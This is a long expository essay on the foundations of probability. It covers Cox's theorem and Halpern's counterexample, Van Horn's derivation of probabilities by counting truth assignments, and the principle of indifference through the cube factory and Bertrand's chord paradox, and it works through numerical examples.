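If A is certain, "A and B" is as plausible as B, so w(B) = w(A) × w(B) for every B, and w(A) must be 1. By a similar argument, w(A) must be 0 or infinity if A is impossible. Jaynes chooses 0 by convention.

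### The rule for "not"

From here on, S acts on the relabelled values. "Not not A" is the same proposition as A, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this equation, but S also has to fit the product rule.

Let y be the value of B and x the value of "A and B". Now consider "B and not A". By the product rule, its value is that of B times that of "not A" given B, which is y × S(x/y). But "B and not A" also says that B is true and "A and B" is false. The value of "not both" is S(x). Given "not both", the value of "not B" is S(y)/S(x), because "not B" already rules out both being true. So B has the value S(S(y)/S(x)), and the two routes agree only if

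y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

With a fair die, let B be "odd" and A be "the die shows 1", so that y = 1/2 and x = 1/6. If S(x) = 1 − x, the left side is 1/2 × 2/3 and the right side is 5/6 × 2/5. Both equal 1/3, the probability of B without A (a 3 or a 5). The function S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) also falls from 1 to 0 and gives back x when applied twice, but it fails the equation because it makes the left side 1/4 and the right side 20/77, or about 0.26.

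The only functions that always pass have the form S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), where m is some positive number. This means that w(A)^m + w(not A)^m = 1. If we define p as w^m, the exponent disappears, and the product rule is unaffected because raising both sides to a power does not disturb it. The result is

p(A and B) = p(B) × p(A | B)

p(A) + p(not A) = 1.

The rule for "or" follows from these two, because "A or B" means that A and B are not both false. Jaynes points out that "and" and "not" are enough to build every compound proposition. Four basic propositions have 16 possible combinations of true and false, and the probabilities of these combinations fix the probabilities of all 65,536 propositions that we can build from the four.

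Deductive logic is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. If A implies B and A is true, the product rule gives B a probability of 1. Jaynes called probability theory extended logic because its rules also cover cases that deduction can't settle, such as when A implies B and we learn only that B is true. Suppose that rain always makes the street wet, the probability of rain is 0.3 and the probability of a wet street is 0.5. Seeing a wet street then raises the probability of rain to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

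Cox argued that plausibilities are isomorphic to probabilities, which means that some continuous, one-to-one change of scale turns them into probabilities. For example, if we measure plausibility in odds, a fair coin's landing heads has plausibility 1, and a proposition with probability 3/4 has plausibility 3. The negation rule is then S(x) = 1/x, and the conjunction rule is F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y). For heads on two tosses, F gives 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 1/4. Odds break Kolmogorov's axioms as written because they can exceed 1, but someone who reasons with them by these rules reaches the same conclusions as someone who uses the corresponding probabilities.

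### Where the proof has a gap

Cox's theorem relies heavily on the condition that F is strictly increasing. The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a set of plausibilities for which S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y, so F is not strictly increasing. This F gives the same result whichever way three plausibilities are grouped, but no change of scale can turn it into multiplication, because combining x with x gives x again, and only 0 and 1 equal their own squares.

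Suppose B has plausibility 0.5, and new evidence raises the plausibility of A given B from 0.6 to 0.9. If F returns the smaller of its two inputs, the plausibility of "A and B" stays at 0.5. Under the product rule of probability, it rises from 0.30 to 0.45. Van Horn thinks many people would expect a rise but acknowledges that some would not. In possibility theory, a rival calculus that Dubois and Prade helped to develop, the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B.

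In *The Geometry of Knowing*, the aerospace engineer Moriba Jah (2026) compared a standard probabilistic method for tracking an object in orbit with one based on possibility theory. The simulation covered two days and included an unexpected manoeuvre. Both methods ended up accurate to about a metre, but only the possibility-based one gave a lasting signal that something had gone wrong. This suggests that possibility theory is useful, but it does not show that probability theory failed, because the probabilistic filter was one particular approximation.

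Requiring F to be smooth and strictly increasing excludes this rival. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) showed that this requirement is not enough, contrary to what most people had thought for decades. Halpern's example has twelve points in four groups of three. Each point has a weight, and the plausibility of one set of points given another is the first set's share of the second set's weight, as in ordinary probability, except that whenever the given set includes the whole last group, Halpern moves a tiny amount of weight, δ, from that group's first point to its second. The table leaves out a scale factor that differs for each group.

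| Group | Weights | First two points, given the group | First point, given the first two | First point, given the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must combine the third and fourth columns to give the last one. We can use F to combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in two ways. If we start with the first two numbers, group 2 gives 5/19, and group 4 then gives (3 − δ)/19. If we start with the last two, group 1 gives 3/11, and group 3 then gives 3/19. The results differ, so these plausibilities are not isomorphic to probabilities. Yet Halpern proved that F can take these values and be infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing, and that S can be 1 − x.

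The argument from two groupings assumed three propositions whose plausibilities form a chain, with the plausibility of C first, then B given C, then A given B and C. Among the twelve points, 11/19 and 5/11 occur together in a chain, as do 5/11 and 3/5, but no chain contains all three, so the equation need not hold for them.

The logician Jeff Paris had already recognized in 1994 that the proof needed another condition. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, the domain must contain a chain of propositions whose plausibilities come as close to them as we like. This density condition makes the proof rigorous, but no finite domain can satisfy it. For a single fair die, for example, conditional probabilities can take only 13 values, and none lies between 1/4 and 1/3. Halpern concluded that the theorem does not apply to finite domains, which matter most in many applications.

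### One rule for every problem

Paul Snow replied in 1998 that Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumes that the equation for F holds for all values. Halpern called his own statement a "glaring inaccuracy" but did not think the correction helped Cox much. If F is smooth and satisfies the equation everywhere, it is already multiplication on some scale, so Cox had assumed something very close to his conclusion. Cox's proof also needs the more complicated equation for S to hold for all values. Halpern found it hard to see this as a natural requirement, and knew of nobody except Paris who had mentioned it.

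A better reply is that we want one logic for all problems, so F must be the same everywhere. Consider a bag of 19 balls, of which 11 are coloured, 5 of the coloured ones are red, and 3 of the red ones are striped. Drawing a striped red ball involves the chain 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, which Halpern's twelve points lacked. His F gives this event two plausibilities, 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19, so his example works only if we don't apply the same rules to this bag.

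Halpern himself proved a version of the theorem along these lines. It requires S and F to be the same in every domain, but the chains needed for the density condition may be spread over many finite domains. He grants that this seems to fit the philosophy of both Cox and Jaynes. He still objects that it rules out a notion of belief with only finitely many grades, such as "impossible", "unlikely", "likely" and "certain".

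Van Horn justifies such a scale by arguing that mathematics could hardly have advanced if every new subject had required new rules of logic. He adds that even a single finite domain can call for infinitely many plausibility values, because we can have infinitely many states of information about it. For example, if we know only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller and narrower.

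This answers Halpern if the aim is a general logic, as Jaynes's was. It is less persuasive as a demand on people. Someone who only ever sorts claims into five grades of plausibility is not obviously reasoning inconsistently, and the theorem does not apply to them.

Other authors have tried to replace the density condition with something more natural:

- Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, require the rules to stay consistent when we imagine the same situation happening again, independently. This lets in a pair of dice, which the density condition shuts out. Repeating an uncertain event many times makes it less and less plausible that it happens every time, and so supplies the missing values. They find it interesting that repetition, the central idea of frequentism, should do this job.
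- Dupré and Tipler (2006), in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, require that it makes no difference which numbers we choose for the two ends of the scale. Then F(x, y) = x × F(1, y) = xy, and Halpern's example fails at once. The proof is short because the axiom is strong. It excludes the odds scale from the start, whereas Cox's approach lets us convert it.
- Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, treats every finite set of statements as part of a larger one and does not assume that their values are real numbers. Additivity still follows, up to a change of scale. Ordinary probabilities are the special case that remains well behaved when we restrict attention to part of the statements.

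Recent work that relies on the theorem sometimes omits these conditions. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents probability as the only consistent extension of logic if degrees of belief are real numbers, they reduce to classical logic in the limit of certainty, and equivalent lines of reasoning agree. Halpern's twelve-point example meets all three conditions within its own domain. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives Bayes' theorem "from consistency", but its list of intuitive requirements includes the product rule, which Cox set out to prove.

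### Is one number enough?

All these repairs still assume that a single real number represents the plausibility of each proposition. Any two real numbers can be ordered, so any two propositions can be compared in plausibility. Keynes denied this in his umbrella example, so he would have rejected the proof's first assumption.

The statistician Glenn Shafer objects that one number cannot describe both how far we believe a proposition and how far we doubt it. In his theory of belief functions, a person with no evidence about life around the star Sirius gives both "there is life" and "there is no life" a degree of belief of 0. Someone with proof that there is none gives the first 0 and the second 1. The two people give "there is life" the same degree of belief but its negation different ones, so no function S can determine the second from the first.

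Shafer argues that probability misrepresents ignorance. Suppose we don't know whether there is life around Sirius. If we divide our belief equally between life and no life, life has probability 1/2. If we divide it equally among life, planets without life, and no planets, life has probability 1/3. Van Horn answers that the two lists reflect different information, because whoever writes the second one knows that life requires planets. This removes the contradiction but does not settle which list to start from.

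Jaynes argues for single numbers on the grounds that his robot has to store plausibilities as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. This argument is weak, because a machine can store two voltages as easily as one. He is more careful when he says only that it is worth finding out whether a robot could use a unique numerical measure of plausibility without contradiction, and that he does not claim human minds have one. Van Horn defends single numbers because theories with two numbers are more complicated and lose the simple rule of choosing the action with the greatest expected benefit. He concedes that whether one number is enough is the most important disagreement about the theorem. He also notes that Philippe Smets derived belief functions from a different list of requirements, much as Cox derived probability. Theories of imprecise probability, which give a proposition a range of values,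 also reject the single-number assumption.

In Keynes's two urns, the probability is the same but the weight of the evidence differs. A Bayesian can express this difference by spreading probability over the possible proportions of white balls in the second urn. This is a partial defence of single numbers, since a system of them can represent weight if we look at more than one proposition.

The dispute has practical consequences in law. Some legal scholars hold that courts should compare how plausibly each side explains the evidence, but they do not say how plausibility relates to probability. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) uses Cox's theorem to relate them, and concludes that the ratio of the two sides' plausibilities equals the ratio of their posterior probabilities. This follows only if a juror's plausibilities are single numbers that also satisfy the theorem's other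 conditions, which Shafer denies.

### Is every proposition true or false?

The philosopher Mark Colyvan pointed out that Cox's theorem depends on the law of excluded middle, the principle that either A or "not A" is true. The derivation used this principle in treating "not not A" as the same proposition as A. That step is invalid in some logics, including the intuitionistic logic that some mathematicians use, in which disproving "not A" does not prove A.

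Jaynes restricts his robot to propositions that are definitely true or false. This allows the proposition that Beethoven and Berlioz met, even though nobody may ever find out whether they did, but not the proposition that Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's. Jaynes also conjectured that a logic with more than two truth values is either equivalent to ordinary logic on a larger set of propositions or inconsistent.

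Van Horn distinguishes degrees of plausibility from degrees of truth. If we have only seen Jim sitting at a table, we may be unsure whether he is over six feet tall, although the statement is either true or false. "Jim is tall" may be only partly true even after we have measured him. Van Horn suggests replacing such a vague statement with a definite one, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall".

This is a good way to handle vague evidence, but it restricts the theorem and does not refute Colyvan. Cox's argument extends classical logic, so people who reject classical logic in some area have no reason to accept the extension there.

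### Rules without values

For those who accept its assumptions, the theorem justifies the rules of probability but does not determine the particular values. The two sets of priors for Laplace's urn both obey the product and sum rules, so Cox's argument gives no reason to prefer either.

A subjectivist can therefore accept the theorem and still choose their own priors. Jaynes needed a further principle, and took it from the last part of his third desideratum, which requires that the same state of knowledge lead to the same plausibilities. He regarded the principles for assigning probabilities as fully half of the theory that current applications need, and noted that Kolmogorov's system contains none of them.

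*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) similarly objects that Kolmogorov's and Cox's axioms tell us only how to calculate one probability from another. It adds the principle of indifference as an axiom and defines the probability of A as the evidence for A divided by the evidence for "A or not A". Van Horn returned to the problem in 2017 with a theorem that derives the probabilities' values as well as the rules by counting the ways a premise can be true.

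## Fixing the numbers by counting truth assignments

*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) uses propositional logic, in which symbols stand for basic statements such as "the die shows 2" and formulas combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A truth assignment makes each symbol true or false, and it satisfies a formula if it makes the formula true. A premise X entails a conclusion A when every truth assignment that satisfies X also satisfies A. Van Horn asks how plausible A is, given X, when only some of the assignments that satisfy X also satisfy A.

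He treats the plausibility of A given X as a function of those two formulas alone, so whatever we know about dice or ravens has to go into the premise X. The same function serves every subject. Halpern's counterexample to Cox's theorem doesn't apply, because it uses a function made for one small domain of twelve points.

Van Horn places four requirements on this function, each modelled on something that already holds for entailment:

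- Equivalent formulas are interchangeable. If we know that a die shows an odd number, "it shows less than 3" and "it shows 1" amount to the same thing, so they are equally plausible.
- Defining a new symbol changes nothing. We may add to the premise that "the throw wins" is short for "the die shows 5 or 6", and a 2 stays exactly as plausible as before.
- Irrelevant information changes nothing. Adding "the cat is asleep" to a premise about a die makes no difference to a 2. Information counts as irrelevant if it is consistent and has no symbol in common with the premise or the conclusion.
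- Strict implication keeps its order. "The die shows 1" implies "the die shows an odd number", but the reverse does not hold, so the odd number is strictly more plausible.

He does not assume that plausibilities are real numbers, or even that we can always compare two of them. He proves that they nevertheless match the fractions from 0 to 1, in the same order, and that the fraction for A given X is

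P(A | X) = (number of truth assignments that satisfy both A and X) / (number that satisfy X).

For a die, the premise is that exactly one of six symbols is true, one for each face. Six truth assignments satisfy this premise, and one of them makes "the die shows 2" true, so the probability is 1/6. This is Laplace's formula, but Van Horn derives it instead of adopting it as a definition. The cases are truth assignments, so nobody has to judge beforehand that they are equally possible.

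### Why the requirements lead to counting

Suppose the premise is "a or b" and we want to know how plausible a is. Three truth assignments satisfy the premise: both are true, only a is true, or only b is true. We can define a new symbol for each, with t1 for "a and b", t2 for "a and not b", and t3 for "b and not a". Adding these definitions to the premise does not change the plausibility of a, and it makes a equivalent to "t1 or t2".

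The premise and the definitions together are also equivalent to saying that exactly one of t1, t2 and t3 is true, a means "t1 or t2", and b means "t1 or t3". Here a and b appear only in their own definitions, so we can drop those definitions. We are left with the plausibility of "t1 or t2", given that exactly one of t1, t2 and t3 is true.

The same steps work for every premise and conclusion. If n truth assignments satisfy the premise and m of these also satisfy the conclusion, the problem reduces to finding how plausible it is that one of the first m symbols is true, given that exactly one of n symbols is true. The plausibility of the conclusion given the premise can therefore depend only on m and n.

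Adding an irrelevant premise, that exactly one of the unrelated symbols "heads" and "tails" is true, splits each of the three truth assignments into two, so 2 out of 3 becomes 4 out of 6. The plausibility has to stay the same, so it can depend only on the ratio of the two counts.

Different ratios correspond to different plausibilities, because a proposition that implies another without being implied by it is strictly less plausible. For example, 2/3 and 3/4 can be written as 8/12 and 9/12. If exactly one of twelve symbols is true, "one of the first eight is true" implies "one of the first nine is true", but not the other way round. So a ratio of 3/4 corresponds to a strictly greater plausibility than a ratio of 2/3.

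The rules of probability then follow from counting. If 12 truth assignments satisfy X, 6 of these satisfy B, and 4 of those 6 also satisfy A, the product rule gives 4/12 = 6/12 × 4/6. Van Horn also shows that counting meets all four requirements, so the requirements are consistent.

The proof uses neither Cox's function F nor the density condition, so several of Cox's critics would have to object to the requirement on strict implication instead. In Shafer's theory, someone with no evidence about the star Sirius gives a degree of belief of 0 to both "there is life there" and "there are planets there". Van Horn's requirement forbids this, because life there implies planets but not the reverse. It also forbids a scale with only four grades of plausibility. "More than 5 millimetres of rain" implies "more than 4", which implies "more than 3", and so on. Each statement in the series needs a higher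 grade than the one before.

Van Horn summarised the theorem in a post, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*. A reader objected that the requirement gives every logically possible world a probability above zero, which is "a pretty strong assumption". Van Horn replied by asking how anyone could be completely confident that a world is impossible without information that rules it out. This is a good reason not to give any of these worlds zero probability, but it does not show that they should be equally probable. Their equal probabilities come from the theorem's requirements on equivalence and definitions.

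### Bertrand's boxes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised a puzzle that shows how easy it is to count the wrong cases. Three identical-looking boxes stand in a row, each with two drawers that hold one coin apiece. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has one of each. You don't know which box is which. You open the first drawer of the second box and find a gold coin. What is the probability that its other drawer also holds gold?

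It is tempting to count two cases, since the second box must be the gold one or the mixed one, and to answer 1/2. But the premise covers all six drawers. Twelve arrangements are possible before you open anything, and six of them put gold in the drawer you opened:

| First box | Second box | Third box | Other drawer of the second box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold, gold | Gold, silver | Silver, silver | Silver |
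| Silver, silver | Gold, silver | Gold, gold | Silver |
| Gold, silver | Gold, gold | Silver, silver | Gold |
| Silver, gold | Gold, gold | Silver, silver | Gold |
| Silver, silver | Gold, gold | Gold, silver | Gold |
| Silver, silver | Gold, gold | Silver, gold | Gold |

The other drawer holds gold in four of the six cases, so the probability is 2/3. When the mixed box is not the one opened, its coins can be in either order, which doubles the number of cases. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Each box has a prior of 1/3, the gold box is certain to show gold, and the mixed box does so half the time, so the posterior for the gold box is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

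### Carnap's objection

Counting gives every truth assignment the same weight, and Carnap rejected this measure because it makes learning from experience impossible. Van Horn accepts that seeing black ravens doesn't change the probability that the next one is black if the premise doesn't connect the ravens with one another.

Van Horn points out that Carnap's preferred measure, m*, breaks the rule about irrelevant information, because it builds in a connection between individuals that is not in the premises. If we think ravens tend to resemble one another, we should put that in the premise. He quotes Jaynes's complaint that Carnap never saw that different inductive rules correspond to different prior information.

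Van Horn expresses the connection with hidden variables, which are statements whose truth nobody observes. In a small version, suppose that the share of ravens that are black is 0, 1/2 or 1, and that each raven is in one of two hidden states. If the share is 0, a raven is black in neither state. If it is 1/2, a raven is black only in the first state, and if it is 1, in both.

For two ravens there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 truth assignments. The first raven is black in 6 of them, 4 with a share of 1 and 2 with a share of 1/2, so its probability of being black is 1/2. Both ravens are black in 5 of them. After we see one black raven, the probability that the next is black is therefore 5/6.

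Finer divisions bring the probability closer to 2/3, the value Carnap's m* gives. With eleven possible shares (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and ten hidden states for each raven, the probability that the next raven is black after one black raven is 0.70. With 101 shares and 100 states it is 0.67, and in the limit it is 2/3.

The small example also shows how equally weighted truth assignments can give unequal probabilities. The probability that both ravens are black is 5/12, and so is the probability that neither is, but the probability that only the first is black is 1/12. We get these numbers by counting the truth assignments for each visible outcome, whatever the values of the hidden variables, and some outcomes have more assignments than others. For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, five equally weighted hidden states are enough, with three leading to heads.

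### Does this settle the prior?

Suppose the premise about Laplace's urn with two balls is that each ball is white or black, and that each of three draws picks one of the two balls. Then 4 × 8 = 32 truth assignments satisfy the premise. The first two draws are white in 12 of them, and all three are white in 10, so the probability that the third draw is white, given that the first two were, is 10/12, or 5/6.

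Suppose instead the premise is that the number of white balls is 0, 1 or 2, and that each draw has two hidden states, as the ravens did. There are 3 × 8 = 24 truth assignments. The first two draws are white in 10 of them, and all three are white in 9, so the probability that the third draw is white, given that the first two are, is 9/10. The two priors gave this answer and the previous one earlier, and the theorem allows both.

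Van Horn can reply that the two premises contain different information. If two vocabularies express the same propositions, the requirement on definitions guarantees the same probabilities. For a quantity with three possible values, the symbols can mean "it equals this value" or "it is at most this value", and either way there are three truth assignments. The method also improves on m*, where adding a second predicate lowered the probability of another F after one F from 2/3 to 3/5. Here an extra symbol that the premise doesn't mention doubles both counts, so their ratio stays the same.

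The protection does not extend to statements that only draw finer distinctions. Franklin reports a standard objection to the principle of indifference. A ball in an urn could be white, red or blue, which suggests a probability of 1/3 for white, but it could also be described as white or not white, which suggests 1/2. Counting gives 1/2 if the premise contains no information about colour, and 1/3 if we add that the ball is exactly one of white, red and blue. This change is defensible, since we have learned which colours are possible. But if we then add that a blue ball is either light blue or dark blue, and that no other ball is either, the probability of white drops to 1/4, although we have added hardly more than a remark about the word "blue".

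We have the same freedom with the ravens. Van Horn's premise lists the possible shares of black ravens in equal steps. If we list the square root of the share in equal steps instead, and the steps are very fine, the probability that the first raven is black changes from 1/2 to 1/3. After one black raven, the probability that the next is black changes from 2/3 to 3/5. Van Horn shows that a similar construction works for any continuous distribution of shares.

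The theorem therefore moves the choice of prior into the premise. This has some value, because people who disagree can look for the formula on which they differ. Deductive logic doesn't choose our premises either. But nobody knows that a raven has a hundred hidden states. The premise includes them only to produce the desired probabilities, and anyone who wants a different prior can write a different premise. A subjectivist could accept the theorem and treat the premise as a record of personal opinion. Van Horn leaves open whether propositions can express all our background information, such as a vague sense that two things tend to go together.

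### Infinitely many possibilities

Counting also needs a finite number of cases. For infinite problems, Van Horn follows Jaynes and takes limits. Suppose we know only that a point lies in a unit square, below the curve y = x². To find the probability that it is also below y = (1 − x)², we cut the square into a grid and divide the number of cells below both curves by the number below the first. As the grid gets finer, the answer approaches 1/4. This method does not yet cover unbounded ranges, such as the whole number line.

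Equal probabilities for infinitely many alternatives conflict with the usual rules. If each has probability 0, they add up to 0, and if each has the same positive probability, the total is infinite. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, by Christopher Fiorillo and two colleagues, avoids the conflict by using hyperrational numbers, which extend the ordinary fractions with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers that obey the same arithmetic. If there are N possibilities, where N is infinitely large, each has probability 1/N. This is greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, and N of them add up to 1. Every possibility is then more probable than an impossibility, whereas standard theory usually gives a single point on a line probability 0.

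Counting truth assignments makes the probabilities add up, but it doesn't settle which possibilities to count. Fiorillo and his colleagues accept that if we distinguish only A from "not A", then A has probability 1/2, even if A is "God exists" or "the sun will rise tomorrow". They blame this unsatisfying result on treating A and "not A" each as a single indivisible possibility. They leave harder cases, such as an unknown distance, to future work.

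They also hold that the points on a line are countable, which contradicts standard mathematics. They attribute the belief in uncountable sets to the axiom of choice, a controversial principle of set theory, but Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers does not use it.

### Swanson's inductive logic

*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2024) uses a richer language than Van Horn's. It has words such as "every" and "some" and allows infinitely long conjunctions, so it can express the usual axioms of set theory. Each basic statement consists of a premise, a conclusion and a number, and means that the premise entails the conclusion to that degree. Swanson gives nine rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Four connect the degrees with deduction, for instance by giving degree 1 to whatever the premise entails. Three are the addition rule, the multiplication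 rule and a rule for limits, and the other two cover cases the rest miss.

Suppose p and q each have probability 0.6, and the probability that they are both true or both false is also 0.6. Then the probability of "p and q" can only be 0.4, but the first seven rules do not always supply it. One of the rules that fill such gaps lets us derive a value whenever every complete assignment of probabilities that extends the given ones includes that value.

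Swanson proves a completeness theorem for the nine rules. Apart from some technical conditions, we can use them to derive a statement from others exactly when it holds in every probability model where the others hold. A model here is a collection of possible situations with probabilities that obey measure theory, the mathematical basis of modern probability. Kurt Gödel proved a similar result for ordinary logic, that we can prove a conclusion from some premises exactly when it is true in every structure where the premises are true. Swanson also shows that every probability space, together with its random variables, corresponds to one of his models.

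This links logic and measure-theoretic probability very closely, but it serves a different purpose from Van Horn's theorem. Swanson adopts the addition and multiplication rules without justifying them, and the nine rules do not fix any starting values. An optional tenth rule, the principle of indifference, requires probabilities to stay the same when we swap symbols consistently. Swanson leaves it out of the basic system because ordinary probability theory allows models that break it.

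Even with this rule, the logic determines less than counting does. Suppose we know only that at least one of two coins shows heads. Swapping the coins shows that each has the same probability of heads. That probability could be anything from 1/2 to 1, while counting gives 2/3.

Swanson thinks the probabilities in his logic cannot be frequencies or propensities, because they are relations between sentences. He does not say whether these relations are logical, evidential or subjective, so his completeness theorem gives no reason to prefer the logical view to the subjective one.

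### What the rules ask of a reasoner

The requirement that equivalent formulas be interchangeable amounts to logical omniscience. A reasoner must give probability 1 to everything that follows from the premise and 0 to everything that contradicts it, however hard the proof is to find.

We can write the statement that 8,633 is prime as a long formula about the binary digits of possible factors, so Van Horn's theorem applies and gives the statement probability 0, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. Someone who has checked only that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number could reasonably estimate the probability at about 0.4, which is roughly the share of primes among numbers of that size that pass the same test. Counting truth assignments can't produce that estimate.

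Subjectivists face the same difficulty, because coherence also requires equal probabilities for equivalent statements. The difficulty is less serious for Keynes's or Carnap's view, since a degree of support can hold between two propositions whether or not anybody has worked it out. It is more serious for Jaynes's view, because his imaginary robot has to calculate the probabilities.

The number of truth assignments doubles with every symbol. With 300 symbols there are about 2 × 10^90, more than the atoms in the observable universe. Often we can count them without listing them all. For example, a premise about 100 ravens with 100 hidden states each has an enormous number of truth assignments, but a short formula gives the count because the ravens are all alike. For formulas without such a pattern, no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. Even finding out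 whether a formula has any satisfying truth assignment is a hard problem. Approximate answers don't remove the difficulty, because we would still need to tell a probability of 0 from a very small one.

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker axioms in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). In his system, something is possible for a person if they do not know it to be false, even if it contradicts other things they know. Someone who has not found the factors of 8,633 can give "8,633 is prime" a probability of 0.4 without breaking any rule.

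*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes another approach, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. The probabilities act as prices for bets, and no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The probabilities obey the ordinary rules in the limit, and the algorithm can learn to expect certain kinds of statement to be true long before it can prove them. But the probability of a statement at any given time depends on how long the algorithm has been running as well as on the premise, so it is not a degree of support in Keynes's sense.

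## Symmetry as a source of probabilities: indifference and Bertrand's paradox

Van Horn's rule gives every truth assignment the same weight. Most people who treat several cases as equally probable rely on the simpler principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives that our information does not distinguish.

The usual argument for the principle of indifference is that unequal probabilities would imply knowledge we do not have. Suppose a prize is in one of three closed boxes, and we know nothing else. Someone numbers the boxes and gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. A friend with the same information numbers them starting with a different box, follows the same rule, and gives that box 1/2. They have the same information but assign different probabilities, which Jaynes's requirement of consistency forbids. Only assigning 1/3 to each box gives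 the same probabilities under every numbering.

This argument works only if we can tell which changes leave our information the same. That is easy when we renumber boxes but much harder with continuous quantities.

### The cube factory

If we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less depends on which quantity we apply the principle of indifference to. Hájek uses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapting it from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

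| Quantity with evenly spread probability | Range | Value when the side is half a foot | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a side | 0 to 1 foot | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 1 square foot | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | 1/8 | 1/8 |

All three rows concern the same event. When a longer list of possible colours for a ball changed the probability of white, Van Horn could answer that the longer list contained extra information. That is harder to argue here, because anyone who knows the range of the side can work out the ranges of the area and the volume. If we spread the probability evenly over the nth power of the side, we get (1/2)^n, which can be any number between 0 and 1 depending on n.

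The problem doesn't specify how the factory works, so we can't assume that length is the natural quantity. If the factory pours a varying amount of plastic into adjustable moulds, volume seems more natural.

### Bertrand's chord

Joseph Bertrand, who devised the puzzle of the three boxes, published a more famous example in the 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord. How probable is it that the chord will be longer than the triangle's sides? (Bertrand asked for the probability that it is shorter, but later writers have turned the question round.)

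Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes closer to the centre than that. There are at least three ways to apply indifference:

- Choose one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that a corner is there. The chord can make any angle from 0 to 180 degrees with the tangent, the line that just touches the circle at that point. It is longer than a side if the angle is between 60 and 120 degrees, so the probability is 1/3.
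- Choose the chord's direction, and then its distance from the centre, evenly between zero and a full radius. It is longer if the distance is less than half a radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand thought that none of the three answers was right or wrong and that the question was badly posed. He wrote that an instruction to choose at random among infinitely many cases is not sufficient.

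### Jaynes's solution

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that the question has a single answer. He agreed that our intuitions about which events are equally probable are unreliable, and he proposed applying indifference to problems rather than events. If the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on anything the question leaves open. Bertrand did not say which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or where it lies, so the probabilities must stay the same if we rotate, rescale or shift the circle. Jaynes called such a set of changes a transformation group.

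Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor, and described each chord by the position of its midpoint. The simplest requirement is symmetry under rotation. Two observers facing different directions have the same information, so the probability density of the midpoint can depend only on its distance from the centre.

For scale, let G(t) be the probability that the midpoint lies within t radii of the centre. Draw a second circle with the same centre and a times the radius, where a is less than 1. A straw that crosses both circles makes two chords with the same midpoint. If the straw crosses the small circle, the probability that the midpoint lies within t of the small circle's radii is G(at)/G(a), by the definition of conditional probability. This holds with or without any symmetry. But somebody who sees only the small circle has the same problem as somebody who sees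 only the large one, so the probability must also be G(t). Therefore

G(at) = G(a) × G(t).

The solutions are G(t) = t^q for any positive number q. The density of midpoints per unit area at distance r from the centre is proportional to r^(q−2). The chord is longer than the triangle's side if t is less than 1/2, so the answer to Bertrand's question is (1/2)^q. The second of the three methods corresponds to q = 1 and the third to q = 2.

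The first method does not belong to this family. If it describes the chords that the straws make on a large circle, then about 48 per cent of the straws that also cross a concentric circle of half the radius cut that smaller circle in a chord longer than the side of its inscribed equilateral triangle. Applying the method directly to the smaller circle gives a third.

Requiring the probabilities to be the same wherever the circle is placed fixes the value of q. If the circle moves an inch north, every straw lying east to west is an inch further south relative to the circle's centre. For the probabilities to stay the same, all distances north or south of the centre must be equally probable, so q = 1 and the probability is 1/2. Jaynes noted that this requirement fixes the answer without the one about scale. If the two had conflicted, he would have concluded that the problem had no solution.

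### The straw experiment

Jaynes tested the result with a colleague, Charles Tyler. Standing up, they tossed broom straws onto a circle 5 inches across drawn on the floor, and counted 128 tosses that crossed it. They sorted the chords into ten groups by length and compared the counts with the prediction that a fraction 1 − √(1 − x²) of the chords will be shorter than x diameters. For example, half should be longer than 4.33 inches, the side of the triangle. Jaynes reported an "embarrassingly low" value of chi-squared, a measure of the gap between prediction and data, so the fit was closer than chance would usually produce. He did not give the value, and he said results from other people would be more convincing.

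The test was small but large enough to separate the three answers. In 128 tosses, a probability of 1/2 predicts 64 long chords and 1/3 predicts about 43, a gap of nearly four standard deviations.

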